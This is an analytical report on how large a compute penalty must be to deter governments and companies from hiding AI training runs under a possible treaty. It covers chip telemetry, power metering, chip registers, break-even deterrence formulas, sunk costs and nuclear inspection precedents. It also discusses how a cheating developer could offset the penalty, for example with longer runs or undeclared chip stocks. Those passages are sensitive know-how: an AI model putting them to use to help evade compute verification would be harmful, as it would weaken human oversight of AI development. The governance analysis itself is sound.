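# How large a compute penalty deters states and commercial AI developers from hidden training runs

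## What a compute penalty is and who might pay it

Companies build the most capable AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and many proposals for controlling AI depend on this. If a law or treaty limits what anyone may train, inspectors can check compliance by monitoring the chips. A developer who wants to break the rule then has to hide the training run, which usually takes more computing power than training openly. The compute penalty is the extra computing power needed.

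A small compute penalty would do little to deter a determined cheat, but a large one might make cheating not worthwhile or require so many chips that somebody notices. It is not known how large the penalty must be to deter a company or a government, and nobody has observed either deciding whether to accept one. The evidence is indirect and comes from theories of deterrence, engineering estimates, what developers spend today when they cannot get the best chips, and the records of states and companies that hid other things.

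### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, thousands of chips process text and other data and adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts the data well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is roughly the minimum scale for training a leading model.

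Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is in effect a single addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly. It also brings new practical abilities, though less predictably. Regulators therefore use compute as a rough stand-in for how capable and how risky a model is likely to be.

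There is no agreed standard for counting the compute used to train a model. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from its main body of data, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must count the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The ratio of a hidden run's compute to an open run's means little unless both are counted the same way.

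### What a verifier can observe

A verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether a regulator, a foreign government or an international inspectorate. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to confirm both that developers used their chips as they declared and that nobody is making undeclared use of chips, either in known data centres or at sites the verifier doesn't know about. A covert training run is one that breaks a rule and escapes both checks. Unmonitored compute means chips whose location or use the verifier does not know.

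One available signal is chip telemetry, the readings a chip takes of its own activity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power draw, but that these are meant for debugging and do little to prevent an owner from falsifying them. Power meters provide a cruder signal. They can easily detect a load like the one from training the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, but distinguishing it from a climate simulation is harder. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

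Network taps are devices that capture the traffic between chips, so that the verifier can compare it with the work the developer declared. A chip register lists every advanced chip by a unique number and tracks it from manufacture to disposal, which is feasible only because so few plants make such chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, on a fairly broad definition). On-site inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues add three sources of evidence that depend on people rather than hardware: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage.

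Much of this does not exist yet in a form that would satisfy a suspicious rival. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and concluded that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One estimate Ansari cites is that tamper-resistant metering on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts disagree about hardware checks between states. Optimists think they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think they are impossible.

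The state of the monitoring matters for everything that follows, because the penalty depends on it. Where nobody checks, hiding costs nothing extra.

### The penalty in numbers

Write k for the compute penalty. It is the computing power that a hidden run needs, divided by what an open run needs for an equally good model:

k = compute of the hidden run ÷ compute of the open run

Training is more efficient when it uses many of the newest chips, packed closely together and running at full capacity. That arrangement is also the easiest for a verifier to find, and moving away from it wastes computing power. Engineers would need to measure or simulate how much is wasted; the figures below only illustrate what a given k would mean.

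An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak in the number formats common in training, and 40 percent of that is a reasonable assumption for sustained work. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The last column assumes a round price of two dollars per chip-hour.

| Penalty | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Days needed with 29,000 H100s | Cost of computing |
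|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 100 | $140 million |
| k = 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 58,000 | 200 | $280 million |
| k = 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 500 | $690 million |
| k = 10 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 1,000 | $1.4 billion |

The actor can make up for the penalty by using more chips, training for longer, or both. At k = 10, about 92,000 chips running for ten and a half months would do the same work as 290,000 chips running for 100 days. Both options carry risks, because the actor has to obtain the extra chips without the verifier's knowledge, and a longer run gives staff more time to quit and talk.

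A hidden developer could also make up for the penalty by waiting for better methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, and if the hidden developer had access to the same improvements as everyone else, waiting would cancel a twofold penalty in nine months, a fivefold one in about 21 and a tenfold one in about 30. But the resulting model would only be as good as the one the developer could have trained openly at the start, and others would have moved ahead in the meantime. The same article reports that compute in notable training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. At that rate, a tenfold penalty equals roughly a year and a half of growth in the leaders' compute.

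That comparison assumes that the leaders are free to keep growing. If an agreement froze everyone's open training, an actor that cheated slowly would be trying to reach a fixed level, so the same k would hurt it much less.

### Who might pay

A commercial developer, meaning a company with no government helping it to hide, has the least freedom to cheat. It must justify its spending to investors and earn the money back, which normally means selling the model or something built on it. Once the model is on sale, a regulator can ask how the company made something so good with the chips it declared. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the regulator can fine the company or shut it out of the market, and a cloud provider can close its account. Its employees live under the same laws and may report it. A commercial developer's gain from cheating is also fairly easy to express in money, so it at least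 makes sense to calculate a break-even penalty, the value of k above which cheating costs more than it is expected to bring in.

A company's own government may know about a hidden training run and ignore it, or even keep foreign inspectors out. The company may still be mostly privately funded and seeking profit, but it no longer has to fear its domestic regulator. Other countries can still punish it, for example by cutting off its export markets or its supply of imported chips. This can be severe for a firm that sells worldwide, but a firm with only domestic customers may lose little. Its government may also cover the losses if it thinks the model is worth having.

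A state programme, narrowly defined, is one that a government runs or funds for strategic reasons, though the term here also covers shielded companies except where the difference matters. Its budget depends on how urgent the leadership thinks the project is, and the programme never has to sell anything. The government can classify the work and punish people who talk about it. No court can fine the programme, but other states may impose trade restrictions, start a rival programme or, at the extreme, attack the facilities. Whether they would is a political guess. The motive may also be defensive. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting only their own could leave them at a disadvantage. A government that believes its rival is already cheating will value the model very highly, though probably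 not in monetary terms.

People who work on verification disagree about how a penalty affects these actors. Some think it makes hiding a frontier run uneconomic, because an open run already uses tens of thousands of chips and a hidden one would need a multiple of that. Sceptics reply that states can afford the expense and can wait. Others think the penalty matters mainly because the additional chips, electricity and months make discovery more likely.

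Ansari sets different standards for companies and states on a closely related problem, tampering with the chips themselves. For companies and well-resourced groups outside government, protection only has to make circumvention more expensive than compliance. Ansari does not expect expense to stop a nation-state, and asks instead that its tampering leave evidence for inspectors to find, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. These standards rest on reasoning rather than observed behaviour, but they support a sensible starting expectation that expense will deter companies and the risk of exposure will deter states.

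### Compute thresholds in law

Two legal thresholds matter most in December 2026. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

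Earlier American attempts did not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, which triggered a reporting requirement, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 limits the size of a training run; they impose duties on developers that cross a compute threshold. A company that hid a run today would therefore avoid only paperwork and scrutiny, and a frontier developer seems unlikely to double a bill of $100 million or more for that. A cap or a moratorium would create a stronger incentive, because a company that hid a run could build a model that nobody else was allowed to build. Present compliance is weak evidence of how companies would behave under such a rule, and it is subject to little checking. Ansari observes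 that the EU, the United States under the revoked order, and Britain under its voluntary scheme all relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

### The state of international talks

No international agreement in force limits the training of AI models. Researchers have proposed treaties that would, but governments have not taken them up. The most important talks, between the United States and China, have so far covered other topics.

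The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a promise of further meetings and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

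Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gave November 27 as the date for the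 next round of the AI dialogue.

A negotiated cap on training does not look close. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Washington does restrict China's access to chips, without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These controls limit the hardware available for training but not the size of any particular run.

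## Theory of cost: when a penalty makes cheating unprofitable

If governments agreed to cap training runs, a developer tempted to break the cap would have to weigh what it could gain against what it would spend and might lose. The economist Gary Becker first set out the standard analysis of this kind of choice in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In his account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else, and only their costs and benefits differ. He meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it is natural to apply it to an AI company, though applying it to a government is less clearly justified.

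### Becker's model and the break-even penalty

Becker wrote an offender's expected utility, meaning the satisfaction the offender can expect on average, as:

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, including non-monetary satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the function that turns money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f lowers expected utility and so reduces the number of offences.

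A hidden training run differs from Becker's case in two ways. First, Becker's offender keeps Y even after a conviction, like a thief who has already spent the money, but a verifier that discovers a training run early can stop it before there is a model to profit from. Second, the run costs a great deal up front, and the compute penalty multiplies that cost, so the cost needs its own term.

Let V be the value of success and C the cost of an open run. Let p now be the chance that the verifier discovers the hidden run before it has paid off, and let S, the sanction, be everything a discovered cheater loses, from fines to trade restrictions or military attack. An actor whose run stays hidden gains V − kC. One whose run comes to light loses kC + S. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, and assuming for now that the actor cares only about the average result, cheating pays when:

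(1 − p)V − kC − pS > 0

Solving for k gives the break-even penalty:

k* = ((1 − p)V − pS) ÷ C

With no chance of discovery, k* is V divided by C, and the actor would spend up to the full value of the prize. Becker observed in a later lecture that rational thieves would likewise be willing to spend up to the amount stolen on weapons, planning and so on.

The formula also bears on the old argument over whether certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. Becker found that, for a risk-neutral offender, a given percentage increase in the probability of conviction deters exactly as much as the same percentage increase in the punishment. The probability matters more for hidden training runs, because an actor who is discovered loses V as well as S. If V is twice S, a one percent rise in p lowers the break-even penalty three times as much as a one percent rise in S does.

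That result assumes that discovery destroys the value of the run, which is more plausible for a company than for a state. A company can't openly sell a model that a regulator has banned, but a government might finish the run anyway, or keep a copy of the weights and use it. In that case Becker's original assumption fits better, and the break-even penalty rises to (V − pS) ÷ C.

All of this supposes a rule that forbids the run altogether. Where the law allows open runs and only attaches duties to them, as the EU AI Act and SB 53 do, the developer can have V either way and saves only the cost of complying. Call that cost D. Hiding then pays only if:

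D > (k − 1)C + p(V + S)

This is a much harder test for the would-be cheat to meet, as the numbers below will show.

### A worked example

The values of V, S and p here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real case. The hardware cost is better grounded. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, estimates about $50,000 per H100 by multiplying a chip price of $25,000 by 1.64 for the server and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster. At that rate, 20,000 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, cost about $1 billion. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about 72 days, which is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's.

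Suppose a company expects to make $4 billion from the model, would lose $2 billion if the verifier discovered the run, and puts the chance of discovery at 10 percent. Its break-even penalty is (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2) ÷ 1, or 3.4, so a fivefold penalty would deter it but a twofold one would not. With the same chance of discovery, a state that values success at $200 billion and would suffer $100 billion in sanctions breaks even at a penalty of 170.

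These answers depend heavily on V and S. The table holds the chance of discovery at 10 percent and the cost of an open run at $1 billion.

| Actor | Value of success (V) | Sanction (S) | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2 billion | $2 billion | 1.6 |
| Company | $4 billion | $2 billion | 3.4 |
| Company | $4 billion | $20 billion | 1.6 |
| Company | $10 billion | $2 billion | 8.8 |
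| State | $20 billion | $100 billion | 8 |
| State | $50 billion | $100 billion | 35 |
| State | $200 billion | $100 billion | 170 |
| State | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 80 |

For the company, halving the value of the model lowers the break-even penalty by as much as making the sanction ten times larger. A rule that keeps a company from selling an unexplained model may therefore deter it more than a very large fine. For the state, a tenfold penalty is enough if it values success at $20 billion, but far too small if it values success at $200 billion. No one knows which figure is closer for a real government.

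For a given penalty, we can also calculate how much an actor must value success before cheating becomes profitable. For the company, with its $2 billion sanction, the threshold is $2.4 billion at a twofold penalty, $5.8 billion at fivefold and $11.3 billion at tenfold. For the state, with its $100 billion sanction, it is $13 billion, $17 billion and $22 billion. The state's thresholds are proportionally closer together because even a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, as much as the full cost of a tenfold run. Raising the penalty from twofold to tenfold would change the decision only of states that value success at between $13 billion and $22 billion, because states below that range are already deterred and those above it would cheat anyway.

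The same company would have almost no reason to hide a training run if it only had to report it. At a twofold compute penalty, hiding would be profitable only if compliance cost more than $1.6 billion. Even if hiding took no extra compute, compliance would have to cost more than $600 million, because hiding would put $4 billion of lawful income at risk.

C is another weak point. Counting the full $1 billion treats the chips as worthless once the run ends, which is roughly right for an actor that buys them for one purpose and can't resell them without attracting questions. An actor with years of other work for the chips should count only the chip time the run uses. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the cost of computing, the open run costs about $69 million instead of $1 billion, and the company's break-even penalty rises from 3.4 to 49. The accounting method alone can therefore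 make an estimate of the penalty that would deter a company wrong by a factor of more than ten.

The formula leaves out the return on the actor's next-best option, which Becker's own condition includes. A company with several billion dollars to spend could put it into lawful products. If those would earn a profit of $1 billion, the hidden run has to earn more than that to be worthwhile, and the break-even penalty in the main example falls from 3.4 to 2.4. Governments face the same trade-off in principle, but a leadership that regards AI as a matter of survival may not consider any other use of the money nearly as valuable.

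### Limits that money does not lift

At a tenfold penalty, the example run needs 200,000 chips to finish in 72 days and costs about $10 billion. The state that values success at $200 billion would find that cheap, but it would still have to obtain the chips. Export controls or a chip register could make part of the supply unavailable to it at any price.

This limit loosens as the industry grows. According to *AI scaling*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, in about two years and five months 200,000 chips' worth of computing would make up the same share of the total as 20,000 chips' worth does today. An agreement that slowed chip production would keep the limit tight for longer.

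Electricity is a similar constraint. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and 200,000 draw 280. A government can easily pay for that much power, but it can't connect it quickly. Skilled staff are another constraint, and a bigger or longer run gives them more to repair. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 nodes training for more than a day or two without stepping in to fix failures. The practice has surely improved since then, but there are still few engineers who can do this work, and a hidden project can recruit only those it trusts.

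An actor short of chips, power and people can still accept a slower run. On the original 20,000 chips, a tenfold penalty lengthens a 72-day run to 723 days, or about two years. Whether a run that long is worthwhile depends on what other actors do in the meantime.

Sevilla and colleagues worked out why very long runs are usually a mistake. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. By starting now it gets more training time, and by waiting it gets better chips and better algorithms, and perhaps a larger budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that ends on the deadline yields an amount of useful computing proportional to:

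L·e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second accounts for having started with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g, so faster progress means shorter runs. A developer planning a longer run than this would do better to start later.

Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when they counted only better hardware, 1.2 years when they added better algorithms, and 6.5 months when they also added rising budgets. Rahman redid the calculation with recent growth rates and got about 4.5 months. Epoch AI prefers to leave out rising budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run. Its estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Rahman also tried much slower growth, based on correspondence with researchers who have proposed a treaty banning large training runs, and got 740 days.

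Dividing these lengths by the example run's 72 days gives the largest penalty an actor could offset by running the same chips for longer.

| Situation | Yearly improvement | Longest worthwhile run | Largest penalty absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, all three trends (Rahman) | Chips 1.37×, algorithms 3×, spending 3.5× | 4.5 months | 1.9 |
| Race, spending left out (Epoch AI) | Chips 1.35×, algorithms 3× | 8.6 months | 3.6 |
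| Strict slowdown (Rahman) | Chips 1.06×, algorithms 1.5×, spending 1.03× | 740 days | 10 |

So in a race, an actor could make up for a roughly twofold penalty by training for longer, or a somewhat larger one by Epoch AI's figures. Under a strict slowdown, it could make up for a tenfold penalty. A run somewhat longer than the ideal loses only a little, but two years is far beyond the ideal in a race. At Rahman's recent growth rates, the formula implies that a 723-day run yields about 7 percent as much useful computing as a well-timed run with the same deadline. At the slowdown rates, it yields practically the same amount as the well-timed run.

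The more a treaty slowed AI progress, the less a given penalty would deter a patient cheat. If progress stopped completely, g would be zero and no run would be too long. Only the extra expense and the growing chance of discovery would then deter the actor. The proposers of such a treaty want to stop progress in chips and algorithms altogether, so Rahman's slowdown rates are a guess at how far it would fall short.

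The deadline in the formula also applies best to companies trying to compete with the leaders, because they have to consider what the leaders will have by the time they finish. A government that wants a particular military or scientific capability may care much less about that, and could find a run worth completing long after the point at which the formula favors starting over.

### Chips already paid for

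A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A rational actor ignores sunk costs, so even a large compute penalty may add little to the cost it considers. Suppose the state in the example already owns 20,000 chips that the verifier doesn't know about. It has spent $1 billion on them whether or not it uses them for training, so that amount no longer belongs in C. The remaining cost is mostly electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and an assumed price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the open run would use about $4 million worth of electricity. A hidden run on the same chips, with a tenfold penalty, would use $39 million worth and take two years.

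If the formula uses $4 million instead of $1 billion, even the company with a $4 billion prize does not break even until the penalty reaches about 870, so expense deters practically no one. Time, the chance of discovery or better uses for its chips would hold back an actor in this position.

The last of these is a real cost, even though nobody is billed for it, because chips used for a hidden run can't serve paying customers or do other research. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run displaces about $69 million of other work, and the tenfold version about $690 million. A cloud company with a queue of customers would lose the full amount, while a government with idle chips would lose hardly any of it. An agreement that capped training could leave more owners with idle chips, because they could no longer use chips bought for large training runs as planned, though many of those chips could still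 run existing models for customers.

The compute penalty deters least when an actor built up a hidden stock of chips before the agreement began, and more when the actor has to buy every additional chip afterwards. Owners can't secretly move chips from a declared stock, because inspectors are counting them.

Sunk costs also change the decision once a hidden run is under way. Suppose the company in the example expects a threefold penalty, pays in instalments, and learns after spending $2 billion that the true penalty is fivefold. It would not have started had it known this, but it now needs only another $3 billion to finish, against an expected gain of $3.4 billion, so it continues. The case for continuing is even stronger because the verifier may still discover and punish the offence if the company stops, so part of the sanction is sunk too. Promising leniency to actors that stop and confess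 would restore some reason to stop.

For the same reason, a penalty that engineers can calculate in advance deters better than one that cheats discover halfway through.

### Persisting because of past spending

People also persist for reasons that Becker's model of a rational offender leaves out. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played managers investing a company's money. Barry Staw varied whether the students were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had turned out well. Students who felt responsible for a failure then put more money into the failing option than students whose earlier choice had succeeded put into theirs.

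The best-known experiments on sunk costs are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, with no refunds, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. In another question, students imagined running an airline and decided whether to fund a plane invisible to radar after a competitor had brought out a better one. When the airline had already spent $10 million and the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 wanted to pay for the rest. When the airline had spent nothing and the whole project would take its last $1 million of research funds, only 10 of 60 wanted to begin.

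In a test with real money, Arkes and Blumer also sold theatre season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This suggests that the effect of past spending fades within months, though the evidence is modest because the final sample had 54 people.

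Their explanation draws on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses. Someone who has already lost a lot barely feels a further small loss but would strongly feel a recovery, and people especially dislike a loss that is certain. Cancelling a hidden training run would make the money spent on it a certain loss, while continuing would leave some hope of recovering it. Students in the sunk-cost version of the airline question also gave the plane a higher chance of commercial success, 41 percent on average against 34 percent in the other version, so past spending may distort an actor's estimate of V as well as its willingness to continue.

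Later attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two attempts at Staw's experiment, one that failed and one that had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's finding. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three related studies on people's wish to avoid waste and reproduced two. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* lists three attempts by one researcher to replicate a study of past effort with no money involved, all of which failed.

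*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), is the cleanest recent test. They criticized earlier studies for mostly relying on hypothetical questions or leaving room for other explanations. In their experiment, people counted letters in blocks of text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $10. They could then swap it for one with a 20 percent chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had worked for the worse ticket, 23 percent kept it, compared with 7 percent of the 197 who had simply received it. Working for the ticket thus raised the share who kept it by about 16 percentage points. The effect looks real, but most people who had worked for the worse ticket still gave it up.

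Presidents and boards of directors may be no better than students and online volunteers at abandoning a disappointing investment. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and concluded that they are more likely than citizens to keep funding one. In the scenario, a $500 million loan programme had returned less than planned, and a department wanted another $100 million to extend it. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 84 percent of 382 legislators would vote for the extension, against 71 percent of 4,415 citizens.

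That is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect than it appears. The department in the scenario promised that the extra $100 million would be recovered along with the missing money, so a legislator who believed the forecast had a good reason to vote yes. The researchers also varied the shortfall, and a larger loss did not increase support, as it should have if past losses were driving the votes. The extension was supported by 81 percent of legislators when the shortfall was $200 million and 86 percent when it was $50 million, a difference that was not statistically significant. Politicians may trust departmental forecasts more than citizens do. Such trust would also matter for a hidden training run, because its managers would be writing the forecasts.

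A leader can also benefit from persisting in ways that don't appear in the project's accounts. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) used three experiments with a total of 3,888 participants to test how people judge someone who sticks with a failing course. Observers rated such people as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. A minister or chief executive who expects that reaction has a selfish reason to continue.

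Organisations can limit the problem by giving later decisions to people who did not make the first one. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. A public company already has some such arrangements, including auditors and independent directors. A secret programme has fewer, because secrecy restricts how many people can review it, and whoever approved it may be the only person who can cancel it. The behavioural effect therefore probably applies more to governments than to company boards, though no experiment has tested this on anything resembling a secret programme. In either case, the effect makes a hidden run harder to stop once it has begun but has little bearing on whether anyone starts one.

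### Who decides, and what they think the prize is worth

The break-even formula treats a company or a state as one person. In a company, shareholders bear most of the loss from a fine, while executives may collect bonuses long before the fine is due, so the fine needed to deter the executives can be higher than the company's break-even penalty. The threat of prison lowers the fine needed, because executives would serve the sentence themselves. A company also can't lose more than it has. The table above lists a $20 billion sanction as a way to deter a company with a $4 billion prize, but if the company is worth only $5 billion, the other $15 billion adds no deterrence.

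Within a government, the gains and losses from cheating may fall on different people. A leader may be out of office by the time sanctions take effect, and the agency that wants the model may not be the one that deals with an embargo. Other states may also hesitate to carry out a very large threat. Becker raised a similar problem in criminal law, where judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if they think the punishment is too severe. S in the formula should therefore be the sanction the actor expects, which could be well below the one in the treaty.

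V is even harder to know. The example assumes that an undiscovered run produces a valuable model, but training runs can fail or produce a weaker model than expected. If the company gives its run an even chance of working, its break-even penalty falls from 3.4 to 1.6, and the state's falls from 170 to 80. Actors will also disagree about V, and the penalty has to deter the one with the highest estimate. If nine of ten governments correctly conclude that cheating isn't worthwhile, the tenth can still start a hidden run because it overestimates V.

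The remaining assumption is that the actor is risk neutral, meaning that it treats a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion exactly like a certain loss of $1 billion. Many companies would be more cautious. A common way to model caution is to assume that a firm values every doubling of its wealth equally. In the main example, such a firm worth $6 billion breaks even at 2.8 instead of 3.4, because discovery would nearly wipe it out. This much caution helps deterrence, but it changes the break-even point much less than a different estimate of V does.

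Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the likelihood of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did. In Becker's model, this implies that ordinary criminals often like risk.

Politicians seem to take more risks when they see themselves as facing losses. Sheffer and colleagues gave 154 legislators a standard problem, a choice between a safe and a risky response to a disease. When the outcomes were described as gains, 41 percent chose the risky response, compared with 80 percent when the same outcomes were described as losses. Ordinary citizens shifted similarly, from 36 to 71 percent. Answering a hypothetical question about a disease is very different from deciding to break a treaty, but the size of the shift is a reason to worry that a government that believes it is falling behind might accept odds that, by the formula,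 it should refuse.

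## Theory of detection: when the chance of being caught does the work

On one view, a compute penalty deters hidden training runs mainly by raising p, the chance of discovery, and the added expense is secondary. A government that values a model at $200 billion will not give it up to save a few billion on computing, but it might if the extra chips and months make discovery more likely. The idea comes from nuclear arms control and is older than modern AI.

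### Early detection and time to respond

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, a system known as safeguards. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 28 sets two objectives, the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection", and does not mention punishment.

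*IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983), a booklet for general readers, explains how the agency quantified these terms. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. "Timely" depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. This takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. It takes about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have longer to notice that it is missing.

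For AI, the equivalent of this conversion time is the length of the training run. The example run in the previous section takes 72 days on 20,000 chips, so a yearly inspection has about a one-in-five chance of falling within it. With a tenfold penalty, the same chips need about two years, so inspectors arrive at least once, and nearly always twice, before the run ends.

Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks discovery is, which the IAEA admitted it could not know. The IAEA also hoped to make secret diversion less attractive than the alternatives, which included openly leaving the treaty on three months' notice. A state that gives up on hiding an AI training run could likewise openly leave an AI agreement and then train at full efficiency. Other states would at least know about it, but the agreement would probably be over.

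Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, applied a similar test to the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. In a speech that December, reprinted in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile in their territory. But he argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, so they could not keep a force large enough to matter. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told senators much the same, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

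At the ratification hearings, Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The Foreign Service Journal (2009) raises the similar question of whether any remedies would reverse the damage in time.

This standard is demanding, and the worked example shows why it matters. The prize is $200 billion, the sanction is $100 billion and the chips cost $1 billion. If the state could finish the model and keep it, it would come out $99 billion ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Discovery deters this state only if it comes early enough for others to stop the run or make the model useless.

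### Inspection games

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they must choose where and when to look, knowing that a cheat is trying to predict their choice. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally leads the other side to obey the law.

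In a simple version, an inspector decides each month whether to visit a data centre, and its operator decides whether to cheat. The operator gets nothing extra from complying. If it cheats, it gains G if the inspector doesn't visit and loses L if the inspector does. A visit costs the inspector c and, if the operator is cheating, prevents harm worth H.

If the inspector always visits, the operator complies. The inspector then finds nothing and is tempted to save money by not visiting. But if the inspector never visits, the operator cheats, and visiting becomes worthwhile again. A fixed timetable doesn't help, because the operator would cheat between visits. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither able to do better by changing strategy.

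The inspector visits with a probability q at which cheating brings the operator nothing on average:

(1 − q)G = qL, so q = G ÷ (G + L)

The operator cheats with a probability r at which a visit is just worth its cost to the inspector:

rH = c, so r = c ÷ H

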